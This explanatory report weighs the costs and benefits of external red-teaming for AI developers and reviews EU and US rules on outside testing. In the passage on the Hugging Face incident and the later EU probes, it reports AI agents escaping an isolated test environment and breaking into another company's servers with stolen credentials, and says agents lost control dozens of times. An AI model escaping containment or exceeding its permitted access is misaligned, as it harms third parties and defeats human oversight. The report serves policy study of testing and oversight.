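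European law sets a much higher threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU for large online platforms and search engines. OpenAI had reported 159 million for ChatGPT when the Commission designated it as a search engine in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI then had four months to comply with further duties, including assessing and reducing systemic risks (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, 2026). A red team could contribute to that assessment, but the threshold is not a rule about when to hire one.

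A developer can use the tests it has already run to decide when it needs better evidence. After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on accidental failures in N conversations is 3N/n. With 30,000 such tests and a million conversations a month, the bound is 100 failures a month. If the service grows to ten million conversations a month, the bound rises to 1,000. A developer that could tolerate 100 of these failures but not 1,000 should look for better evidence before it grows that far.

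## What does an external red team cost, and what evidence justifies it?

Developers and testing firms mostly keep their fees private, so the best public prices come from government contracts. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the prices of several kinds of AI testing it bought in 2024 for what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI).

### Public prices

| Supplier | Work | Dates | Value | Rough cost per month |
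|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Innovations | Red-teaming with human experts | February to May 2024 | £160,750 | £48,000 |
| Pattern Labs | Hacking evaluations and analysis of safeguards | February to April 2024 | £293,151 | £106,000 |
| Gray Swan | Tests of hacking ability and of agents' safeguards | June to October 2024 | £440,000 | £110,000 |
| Pattern Labs | New attacks on leading models, with defences | September 2024 to June 2025 | £459,875 | £51,000 |

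At the November 2026 exchange rate, these contracts are each worth about $210,000 to $610,000. The Turing Innovations contract is the closest to a commissioned red team. Gray Swan built private hacking exercises and benchmarks, according to BidStats' *aisi dsit offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement* (2024), which the institute could presumably reuse on later models. PublicTechnology reports that the longer Pattern Labs contract, listed at £459,875 by Contracts Finder (2024), required the firm to supply code for new attacks, matching defences and sets of requests that a model should refuse.

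Two of the contracts increased in value by exactly 50% soon after they began. The department first agreed to pay Turing Innovations £107,167, then changed the contract's dates and value in April (Contracts Finder, 2024). The shorter Pattern Labs contract started at £195,434 (separate notice, Contracts Finder, 2024). A developer that budgets only for the first quote may have to stop before the work is finished.

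It is hard to tell whether these were good prices. According to Find Tender's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, the department held no competition for the red-teaming contract because it thought only Turing Innovations could do the work, "owing to technical reasons". The notice doesn't give the number of testers or their hours, so nobody can work out a day rate from it.

Tests of ordinary software are much cheaper. The institute also agreed to pay £150,000 for penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into software) on up to 20 applications a year (Find a Tender). If that covered one year and all 20 applications, testing each one cost £7,500, about a twentieth of the price of the red-teaming contract.

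Private fees are harder to find. Ahmad and colleagues give no prices for OpenAI's external red-teaming. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, but not whether or how much OpenAI will pay them.

Experts with rare knowledge probably cost the most. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) advise developers to pay more for tests that need highly specialised knowledge, such as of chemical or nuclear weapons. They also note that testers need computing power. A developer can supply some of this without paying a larger fee by lifting its usual limits on how many queries a tester may send.

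Bounties look much cheaper than hiring specialists. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first bounty program, in which participants spent 4,700 hours. At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, specialists would have charged $705,000 for the same time. But the participants risked earning nothing, and Anthropic had little control over how they spent their time.

### Bounties and hiring in ordinary software

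Researchers have compared the costs of bounties and staff more carefully for ordinary software. Walshe and Simpson collected data on 212 HackerOne schemes for *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* (2020). The average scheme cost $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about $46,000 to $122,000. It would be expected to receive 156 valid reports a year, about 13 of them on critical flaws, at a cost of about $540 per valid report.

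Walshe and Simpson estimate that an extra software engineer costs $65,133 in the first year, based on the average London salary plus the cost of hiring. The average bug bounty program therefore cost more than one engineer but less than two. Some programs cost far more. Oath, which then owned Yahoo, spent almost $1 million a year, and PayPal's new program cost $3,766 a day because hackers reported so many critical flaws.

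This doesn't show that a bounty is better value than an engineer. Walshe and Simpson had no data on how many flaws an engineer finds or prevents, a limitation they acknowledge. They based the engineer's cost on an average London programmer in 2019, who would cost much less than a specialist in attacking AI systems. Their cost figures also seem to leave out the staff who read the reports, although companies that run bounties complain about the cost of processing poor ones.

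Other research supports bounties. Three academics found them between two and hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring expert security researchers, according to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*. Sridhar and Ng (2021) reached a similar conclusion from a large private dataset, using a statistical method meant to separate cause from correlation. Ng worked for HackerOne, which sells bounty services. According to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021), however, quantifying the benefits "remains elusive".

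All of this is reasonable evidence that bounties are a cheap way to find flaws that many people can recognise, but much weaker evidence about flaws only a specialist would recognise, such as dangerous answers on virology.

### Costs beyond the fee

A developer's staff have to agree on the scope of a test, set up access, answer questions and reproduce the findings. Pattern Labs' longer contract set aside its first month for scoping, and the firm met an institute researcher every week. ITPro reports that OpenAI's four evaluators can receive unfinished models, source code, training data and time with the researchers and engineers who did the work. OpenAI's staff have to arrange all of this, which takes time away from their usual work.

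Outside testing also exposes the developer to risks. A tester who discovers a jailbreak might leak it, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that even a little-known technique can help criminals once it gets out. Testers often have research or business interests, so early access to a model can give them an unfair advantage over competitors. The work can also harm the testers, who spend hours thinking like attackers and reading disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay and mental health support, both of which belong in the budget.

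A badly contained test can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. ITPro reported that misconfigurations by Irregular, an AI testing firm, led to incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Before letting outsiders test a model that can hack, a developer should pay someone to check that the model can't escape the test environment.

Here is an invented budget. The outside team charges $210,000. Two engineers spend seven weeks supporting it, at $5,000 a week each, which adds $70,000. The release slips by two weeks, at $50,000 a week in lost profit. The developer also sees a 1% chance of a leak that would cost it $2 million, which is an expected cost of $20,000. The total is

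$210,000 + $70,000 + $100,000 + $20,000 = $400,000.

The developer would have seen only about half of this on the invoice.

### The cost-benefit rule

A developer should commission a red team when

p × q × L > C.

Here p is the chance that a serious flaw remains, and q is the added chance that this team finds it in time for the developer to fix it. L is the loss that the fix would avoid, and C is the total cost.

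Suppose, again with invented numbers, that p is 0.2, q is 0.4 and L is $10 million. The expected benefit is

0.2 × 0.4 × $10,000,000 = $800,000,

which is twice the $400,000 cost, so the developer should buy. It breaks even when L is $5 million. With the other inputs unchanged, it also breaks even if p falls to 0.1, if q falls to 0.2, or if the cost doubles to $800,000.

That looks like a comfortable margin, but the errors multiply. If the developer has overestimated p, q and L by enough that each should be 30% lower, the benefit is only

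0.14 × 0.28 × $7,000,000 = $274,400,

and the developer should keep its money. It is worth recalculating with pessimistic values for everything before signing a contract.

People are most likely to overestimate q, because it is tempting to use the team's chance of finding the flaw. Suppose the team would find it seven times in ten. In three of every ten such cases, the developer's staff or users would have found it anyway before it did any damage. And in one case in five, the developer would not manage to fix it before release. Then q is

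0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.39.

A team that is very good at finding what the staff would have found next week has a low q.

To estimate L, the developer should multiply the damage a flaw would cause by the chance that it happens, because a flaw that nobody exploits causes no loss. The $10 million in the example could come from a flaw that would cause $50 million of damage and has a one in five chance of being exploited. If users can trigger the flaw by accident, the developer can estimate that chance from the failure rate and the number of users.

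The rule leaves out the value of a clean report, which might lead the developer to drop a restriction that annoys customers or cancel a planned delay. Either change can be worth money, but the report adds that value only if the developer would have acted differently without it.

### Losses that fall on other people

Part of the loss from a flaw usually falls on people outside the company. Suppose that $7 million of the $10 million would fall on customers and strangers, and that they never get it back. If the developer counts only its own $3 million, it values the test at

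0.2 × 0.4 × $3,000,000 = $240,000,

and refuses to pay $400,000 to prevent $800,000 of expected harm. Lawsuits can make the developer pay for more of the damage, but many victims never sue, and a company can't pay out more than it has. A developer that cares about the people its product might hurt should use the full $10 million.

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident gives an idea of how large such losses can be and who bears them. During a test of OpenAI's models in July 2026, AI agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

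OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026)). It also moved resources towards safety (Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026)). OpenAI said that its new security standards required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to its research. It estimated that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors.

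It isn't clear how much of this was due to the incident. OpenAI was also responding to early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so it would probably have had to tighten its security for Astra anyway.

The attack also made work for Hugging Face, which had to go through more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. Commercial AI tools blocked its requests to analyse the attack because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to use an open model on its own computers, according to *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026).

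Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27. Delangue wanted the computing power to help researchers build better defences, so the $100 million is not an estimate of the damage to his company.

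Delangue also said he would not sue because his company, which has about 200 employees, has neither the resources nor the wish for a long court fight with a leading AI developer, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report of his CNN interview. If victims tend not to sue for such reasons, a developer that counts only the lawsuits it expects to lose will spend too little on testing.

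An AI safety group did sue OpenAI in September (ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)), and a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026)). In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

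California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000 per defendant,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. A court could count violations differently, though, and the state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is asking for court-ordered monitoring and secure test environments as well (Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026)). No court had ruled on any of this when the state sued. Even if OpenAI wins, it will have paid its lawyers and used up a lot of its managers' time.

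### Would a red team have prevented it?

Nobody has shown that a commissioned red team would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. A team hired to get harmful answers out of the models would probably never have examined the test environment. One hired to break out of that environment might have found the weakness, but some security researchers blame a misconfiguration, according to Jacobs. A much cheaper check might have caught that. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had been escaping before the attack (CBS News). If he is right, better monitoring might have helped more than another test.

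A developer therefore can't justify a red team just by pointing to the size of the disaster. Suppose an incident like this costs everyone involved an invented total of $100 million. A $400,000 test breaks even when

p × q = $400,000 ÷ $100,000,000 = 0.004.

A 10% chance of a flaw (p) and a 4% added chance of catching it (q) have a product of 0.4%, which would be enough to justify the test. But if the true product is 0.1%, the test is worth only $100,000, and few people can reliably tell 0.4% from 0.1%. A developer that assumes a large enough loss (L) can justify almost any purchase, including a useless one, so it needs some evidence about p and q.

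### Estimating how many flaws remain

Records of earlier testing provide some of that evidence. A developer can draw a discovery curve, which plots the number of different serious flaws found so far against the hours of testing. Suppose four successive blocks of 100 hours produce 16, 8, 4 and 2 new flaws. If each later block produces half as many as the one before, the number still to come is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

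The value of longer testing depends heavily on how quickly new reports decline. Maillart and colleagues fitted a curve to software bug bounties in which the rate of new reports falls as 1/t^0.4, so the total grows roughly as t^0.6 and never levels off. On that curve, testing for twice as long would raise the total by about half, since 2^0.6 ≈ 1.5. Walshe and Simpson found that, after an initial rush, most bounty schemes kept receiving reports at a fairly constant rate, perhaps because the companies kept changing their software and new hackers kept arriving.

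The developer should therefore measure the curve on one unchanged version of the system, against hours of work rather than calendar dates. A curve also flattens when testers get bored or run out of ideas, and the best way to check for this is to bring in a new tester.

The overlap between two teams' findings gives another estimate, as in the trial of staff against outsiders proposed earlier. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, putting them back and seeing what share of the next catch is marked. It works for flaws if the two teams test the same version without sharing their findings.

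Suppose one team finds 20 serious flaws, the other finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team found five of the first team's 20 flaws, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws in the system, the total is

20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60.

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain.

The estimate is rough because it depends on a small overlap. With four flaws in common, the estimated total would be 75, and with six it would be 50. Statisticians often use a version that corrects for small samples:

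(21 × 16) ÷ 6 − 1 = 55.

The estimate's standard error is about 14, so its 95% range runs up to about 83 flaws. At the bottom of the range, the teams have already found every flaw. The developer has learned that between zero and about 50 flaws remain, which is still useful if it had assumed only one or two.

Easy flaws, which both teams tend to find, can make the estimate much too low. Suppose a system has 60 flaws. Ten are easy, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any one of them. The other 50 are hard, and the chance is 10%. Each team finds about 13 flaws, and about 6.9 of them overlap, so the estimated total is

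13 × 13 ÷ 6.9 ≈ 24.

The teams have found about 19 different flaws between them, so the developer would conclude that about five remain, when the true number is about 41. The estimate will also be too low if both teams start with the same public jailbreaks and automated tools, because their lists will look alike.

Differences in speciality push the estimate up. If a team of virologists finds 20 flaws and a team of browser specialists finds 15, with one in common, the formula gives 300. With none in common, it gives no answer. The developer should make a separate estimate for each kind of flaw, using two teams that were both able to find it.

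The developer also has to decide what counts as the same flaw. Two differently worded jailbreaks may exploit one weakness, and a developer that counts them separately will find too little overlap and overestimate the total number of flaws. It also must not fix the flaws the first team found before the second team starts, because the second team would no longer be able to find them.

A developer can use the result to decide whether to pay for a third team. If 30 flaws remain and the third team finds a quarter of them, or about 7.5, a total cost of $400,000 comes to about $53,000 per flaw. The real cost per flaw will probably be higher, because the flaws that two teams missed are likely to be hard to find. The third team is probably worth hiring if a typical remaining flaw would cause $200,000 of expected damage, but not if it would cause $10,000.

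### Evidence for and against buying

The best reason to hire outsiders is that they keep finding serious flaws after the staff think they have finished. AISI's dozen or more reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards are an example. A developer should raise both p and q after a result like that, and lower them if two capable outside teams in a row find only minor problems.

A company also has good reason to pay for an external red team when its own test results fall near a threshold. Suppose its policy blocks a release if experts can find a universal jailbreak in under 20 hours, and its own staff took 22. An outside team might take only 10, which would block the release. If the staff had tried for 300 hours and failed, an outside test would be much less likely to affect the decision.

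A developer can cheaply check whether its staff lack expertise in a subject by giving 20 of the model's answers to them and to one outside specialist, and asking both to mark the dangerous ones. If they mostly agree, the staff can probably judge the rest. If the specialist finds several dangerous answers that the staff thought harmless, the developer's earlier tests in that subject aren't very reliable, and it needs help from people who know the subject.

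On the other hand, a developer with a long list of unfixed flaws should usually spend its money fixing them. If it has 20 serious flaws waiting and can repair five a month, an outside team's new findings will wait four months unless they are worse than the flaws already on the list. Those that wait won't be fixed before a release next month, so q is close to zero.

A developer should also hold off on external red-teaming if the system is about to change. Suppose the developer plans to replace a model in eight weeks. After four weeks of testing and two weeks of repairs, the repaired model would be in use for only two weeks. Some findings may apply to the next model, but the developer could have tested that one instead.

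A developer can get more value from a test by reusing the attacks, especially if they stay useful over several releases. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used red-teamers' prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 generate more like them, and built automated evaluations from the results. Ahmad and colleagues consider such reuse critical because the original work is so expensive.

A company gains little by paying for a test that can't affect any decision. If it has promised a release on Monday and would go ahead whatever the testers found, it should either be willing to move the date or save the money. Before hiring anyone, it could write down which findings would delay the release, which would lead it to remove a feature, and who would decide. If nobody can name a finding that would change the company's plans, it doesn't need the test yet.

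### The next-best use of the money

A red team that passes the cost-benefit rule may still be a worse purchase than something else. With the same invented values as before (a 0.2 chance of a flaw and a $10 million loss), a developer might compare four options:

| Option | Total cost | Added chance of a timely fix | Expected loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside team | $400,000 | 0.40 | $800,000 | $400,000 |
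| Better monitoring | $200,000 | 0.25 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Bounty | $100,000 | 0.15 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| One expert for a few weeks | $50,000 | 0.10 | $200,000 | $150,000 |

The outside team has the largest net gain, but it avoids only $2 of loss per dollar spent, compared with $4 for the expert. A developer with only $150,000 could hire the expert and run the bounty. If the expert and the bounty tended to find different flaws, the developer would get most of the outside team's net gain for less than half the price.

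A developer might do better to hire one of the most prolific bug hunters directly, because a few people find a large share of the flaws in ordinary software. The top five users on HackerOne had submitted almost 10% of all its reports, according to Walshe and Simpson. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) uses data from HackerOne and Facebook to show that prolific hunters also work across many schemes and report the most critical bugs. Trail of Bits sells security consulting, so it has an interest in persuading companies to hire experts, but the HackerOne figures also support hiring them.

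A bounty makes more sense when the product is already public and its flaws are easy to recognise. $400,000 would pay for an average software bounty scheme for almost five years at the prices Walshe and Simpson found. They found only a weak relationship between a scheme's average reward and the number of reports it received, so a developer that wants more reports shouldn't rely on raising rewards alone.

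Monitoring can catch flaws that no tester thought of, and it keeps working after the testers leave. If monitoring adds 20% to computing costs, as OpenAI estimates its own does, $400,000 would cover it for $2 million of computing. But monitoring only catches a failure once it has begun, so it is better suited to an agent whose actions staff can stop or undo than to a model whose answers might help somebody make a weapon.

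These purchases also affect one another. Suppose the developer buys the monitoring first, and it catches half of the flaws the outside team would have found, early enough to prevent the damage. The team's added chance then falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and its expected benefit falls to $400,000, equal to its cost. A developer that has just improved its monitoring should therefore redo the calculation before hiring the team.

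## When do laws and public commitments require outside testing?

Laws and public commitments impose duties on the largest developers, so they are less free to decide against a test than the cost-benefit rule assumes. These duties come in three kinds that people often confuse.

A duty to test adversarially requires somebody to attack the model, but the developer's own staff can do it. A duty to use outside testers requires independent people to examine the model, though they may not have to attack it. A duty to be audited requires only an outside check that the developer follows its stated rules.

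| Rule | Who is covered | Main duty | Applies from | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing, by staff or outsiders | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Those of the same developers that sign | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions | Signing | No separate fine, but the developer loses its easiest way to show that it complies with Article 55 |
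| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Publishing a safety framework and the extent of outsiders' involvement | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar developers | Similar publication, plus incident reports | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls and an external auditor | September 2026 | Nothing, since it is voluntary |

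### Article 55 of the AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that could cause harm across the whole EU market or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the text of *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The requirement doesn't mention outside testers, so a developer could meet it with a good internal red team.

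The duty began on August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. It also explains that a model counts as on the market when its developer builds it into their own product or service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk.

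The European Commission seems to find a role for outsiders in the next paragraph of Article 55, which requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the development, sale or use of their models (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes outside evaluators as a key element of this work and cites the paragraph in support. But the paragraph doesn't mention them either. A developer that used only its own staff could argue that it had obeyed the law as written, but it would have to persuade the Commission, which can fine it.

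### What the Code of Practice adds

The explicit duty to use outside testers is in the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the EU AI Act. According to the Code itself, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

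The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that covers outside testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the Code, and four of them (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) are not on the Commission's list. These four must still comply with Article 55 if it covers their models, but they can show compliance in another way.

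Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model, in addition to assessing it themselves. The independent assessment isn't required if the model passes the "similarly safe or safer" test described earlier, or if the developer starts looking for evaluators early, promptly notifies any it identifies, and still fails to appoint a qualified one. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

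A developer that uses the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. It might reasonably add safeguards or delay the release.

A high price is not one of the exceptions. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "may provide support or resources" to small and medium-sized firms that contact it, but the Code doesn't promise them money or excuse them from the duty.

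### Time, access and skill

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, usually at least 20 business days. A signatory with no evaluator lined up could therefore need eight weeks, with 20 business days for the public call and another 20 for the tests. It would also need time to agree a contract and fix what the evaluators found.

The Code also expects developers to give evaluators enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineering support for problems such as software bugs and unwanted refusals, which can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Where appropriate, evaluators should also get the model's written reasoning, details of its internal calculations, earlier test results and the version with the fewest safeguards. The words "where appropriate" are vague enough that a developer could withhold the internal calculations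 because they aren't relevant to a test, or because it would rather not share them.

Testing teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A relevant doctorate, three years' work in the field, or having designed a widely used test would each indicate this. Outside evaluators also need proper information security and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. In return, the developer may not store or analyse what evaluators type, or the model's replies, without the evaluators' permission.

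The duty is to have outsiders evaluate the model, which is broader than red-teaming. The Code lists red-teaming as one of several methods, along with question sets and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. However, if the developer's case for release depends on its safeguards, the evaluations must include attempts to defeat them. For example, a developer that relies on a filter to block help with weapons would find it hard to justify an outside evaluation in which nobody tried to get past the filter.

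The Code requires the full assessment at least before release. During training, a signatory can use lighter tests, which don't have to meet the conditions in Appendix 3 and so don't require outside testers. A signatory could therefore follow the outside-testing rules and still have an accident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

### Outside testers after release

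The Code separately requires a developer to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. This access must cover the most capable version and a matching version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must also publish its criteria for choosing evaluators.

This is closer to open disclosure testing than to a commission, because the evaluators get access but not necessarily a fee. The developer may not retaliate against them for testing or for publishing the results, so long as they follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing customers' data. It can normally delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of a finding. These terms are considerably better than those Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in existing jailbreak bounties. But they protect only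 evaluators the developer has accepted, and the Code doesn't define an adequate number of evaluators.

Signatories must also cover outside testing in a report to the AI Office before release. They must describe the access and resources that outside testers received, include any reports the testers are free to share, and explain whether the findings affected the decision to release. For example, a developer that gave its testers three days and ignored the results would have to disclose this in the report or let the testers tell the AI Office directly.

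### Industry's objections

Industry lobbyists objected that the draft Code went far beyond existing practice by expecting developers to give outside assessors ample time, engineering help, computing budgets and largely unrestricted access. They wanted it to recognise more ways to use outside assessors. They had a point about existing practice, since most outsiders got short tests and limited access, but those limits are also a reason for the rule.

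A better objection is that detailed access can expose trade secrets or help somebody steal the model. The final text partly addresses this by allowing developers to use security measures and confidentiality agreements and, after release, to have evaluators work on the company's premises or hardware. It also sets the standard at "adequate" access, which is easier for developers to meet but harder to enforce.

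The cost would be hardest to bear for a small company with a very capable model. At the previous section's invented total of $400,000, an outside test would be trivial for OpenAI but could take a large part of a start-up's budget. Whether the Code is fair to such companies depends largely on how much the AI Office actually helps them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that it can now also evaluate models itself and restrict access to them. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is

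0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

For a developer with an annual turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million, or 15% of turnover.

Later in August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set covered safety, security, monitoring and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict its sale in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

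Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the safety requests went to about ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the requests came with guidelines on how to carry out an external evaluation. The Commission clearly expects outside evaluation.

At a July workshop with experts from 19 organisations, the AI Office proposed scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from the developer's management, finances and operations. The proposal could still change. If a developer hires an unqualified firm now, the Office may give the firm's report little weight.

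In the autumn, the European Commission began looking into incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for details of every containment breach, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

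It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute its reach, and some of them argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Article 55 supports the Commission's position because it mentions risks from a model's development. The lawyers' argument is stronger for a model that its developer never releases. If their argument succeeds, the Act won't require developers to test such a model adversarially, although the model could still do a lot of damage.

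### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 requires disclosure more than testing. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures taken to reduce them. When they release a new model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum for that involvement, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting very little.

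Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises that outsiders will attack every major model before release, that promise becomes a legal duty. This may discourage clear promises, because a company that promises outside tests only "where appropriate" is much less likely to break its word.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for annual audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor under such a law might check whether a company did the red-teaming it promised, but would not necessarily do any.

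In 2025, California's SB 813, as introduced, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify developers who chose to take part. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, proposed a state register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. Measures like these could make it easier to find a trustworthy assessor, but neither bill proposed a general duty to hire a red team.

### The White House Accord

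On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that nobody can enforce in court. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, so it is mainly a commitment to be audited.

The Accord could still influence what companies do, because an auditor who asks for evidence of safety testing will notice if there isn't any. But a company could appoint an auditor and never pay outsiders to attack its models.

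### What developers promise in their own frameworks

The leading developers' own promises leave them more discretion than the Code does. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluation of a model's dangerous abilities if OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. It has a similar provision for having outsiders attack the model's safeguards. OpenAI judges both conditions itself, and no capability level automatically triggers outside testing.

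Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows for outside evaluators where the company needs their expertise, but doesn't commit the company to using them for every model near a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, provides for outside experts to review the company's own risk reports in certain circumstances. Their review could expose a weak argument, but reading a report may not reveal a jailbreak that the company's staff missed.

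All three companies have signed the EU Code, which is more binding than these documents, but it doesn't specify which evaluators they must use. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of the UK institute's pre-release testing in September. That would not have broken the Code's Appendix 3.5 if other qualified outsiders had assessed the model or an exception had applied.

A developer could strengthen its promise by stating what triggers outside testing, the minimum testing time and who can grant an exception. For example, it might promise that outsiders will spend at least 20 business days attacking any model that scores within a set distance of a biological-weapons threshold in the developer's own tests. An outsider could then check whether the developer had kept its promise.

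### Developers below the thresholds

Most companies that build AI products are below all these thresholds. The tutoring app and the bank from earlier in this report would normally not have to commission a red team under any of the rules in the table. Other laws, such as those on medical devices or banking, may require separate tests.

A small company can still benefit from its supplier's duties. Under the AI Act, a business that builds on someone else's general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office if it believes the supplier has broken the rules. A well-supported complaint could lead to an inquiry, according to Mondaq. The bank could complain if its supplier refused to provide information the Act entitles it to.

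The thresholds are also a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model is. A specialised biology model like the one in the earlier example might take far less than 10^25 operations to train, and its developer might have almost no revenue, so it could fall outside all of these rules.

Even the largest developers have to decide for themselves whether to pay outsiders to test for less severe harms. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. SB 53 covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A flaw that makes an assistant sometimes send one customer's private email to a stranger may fall outside both.

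## Does it matter who pays the testers and what the contract allows?

A developer that commissions a red team usually chooses the testers, pays them, and decides what they may see and whether to hire them again. This gives the testers good reasons not to upset the developer. They can please it without lying, by stopping their search a little early or describing a serious flaw in mild terms.

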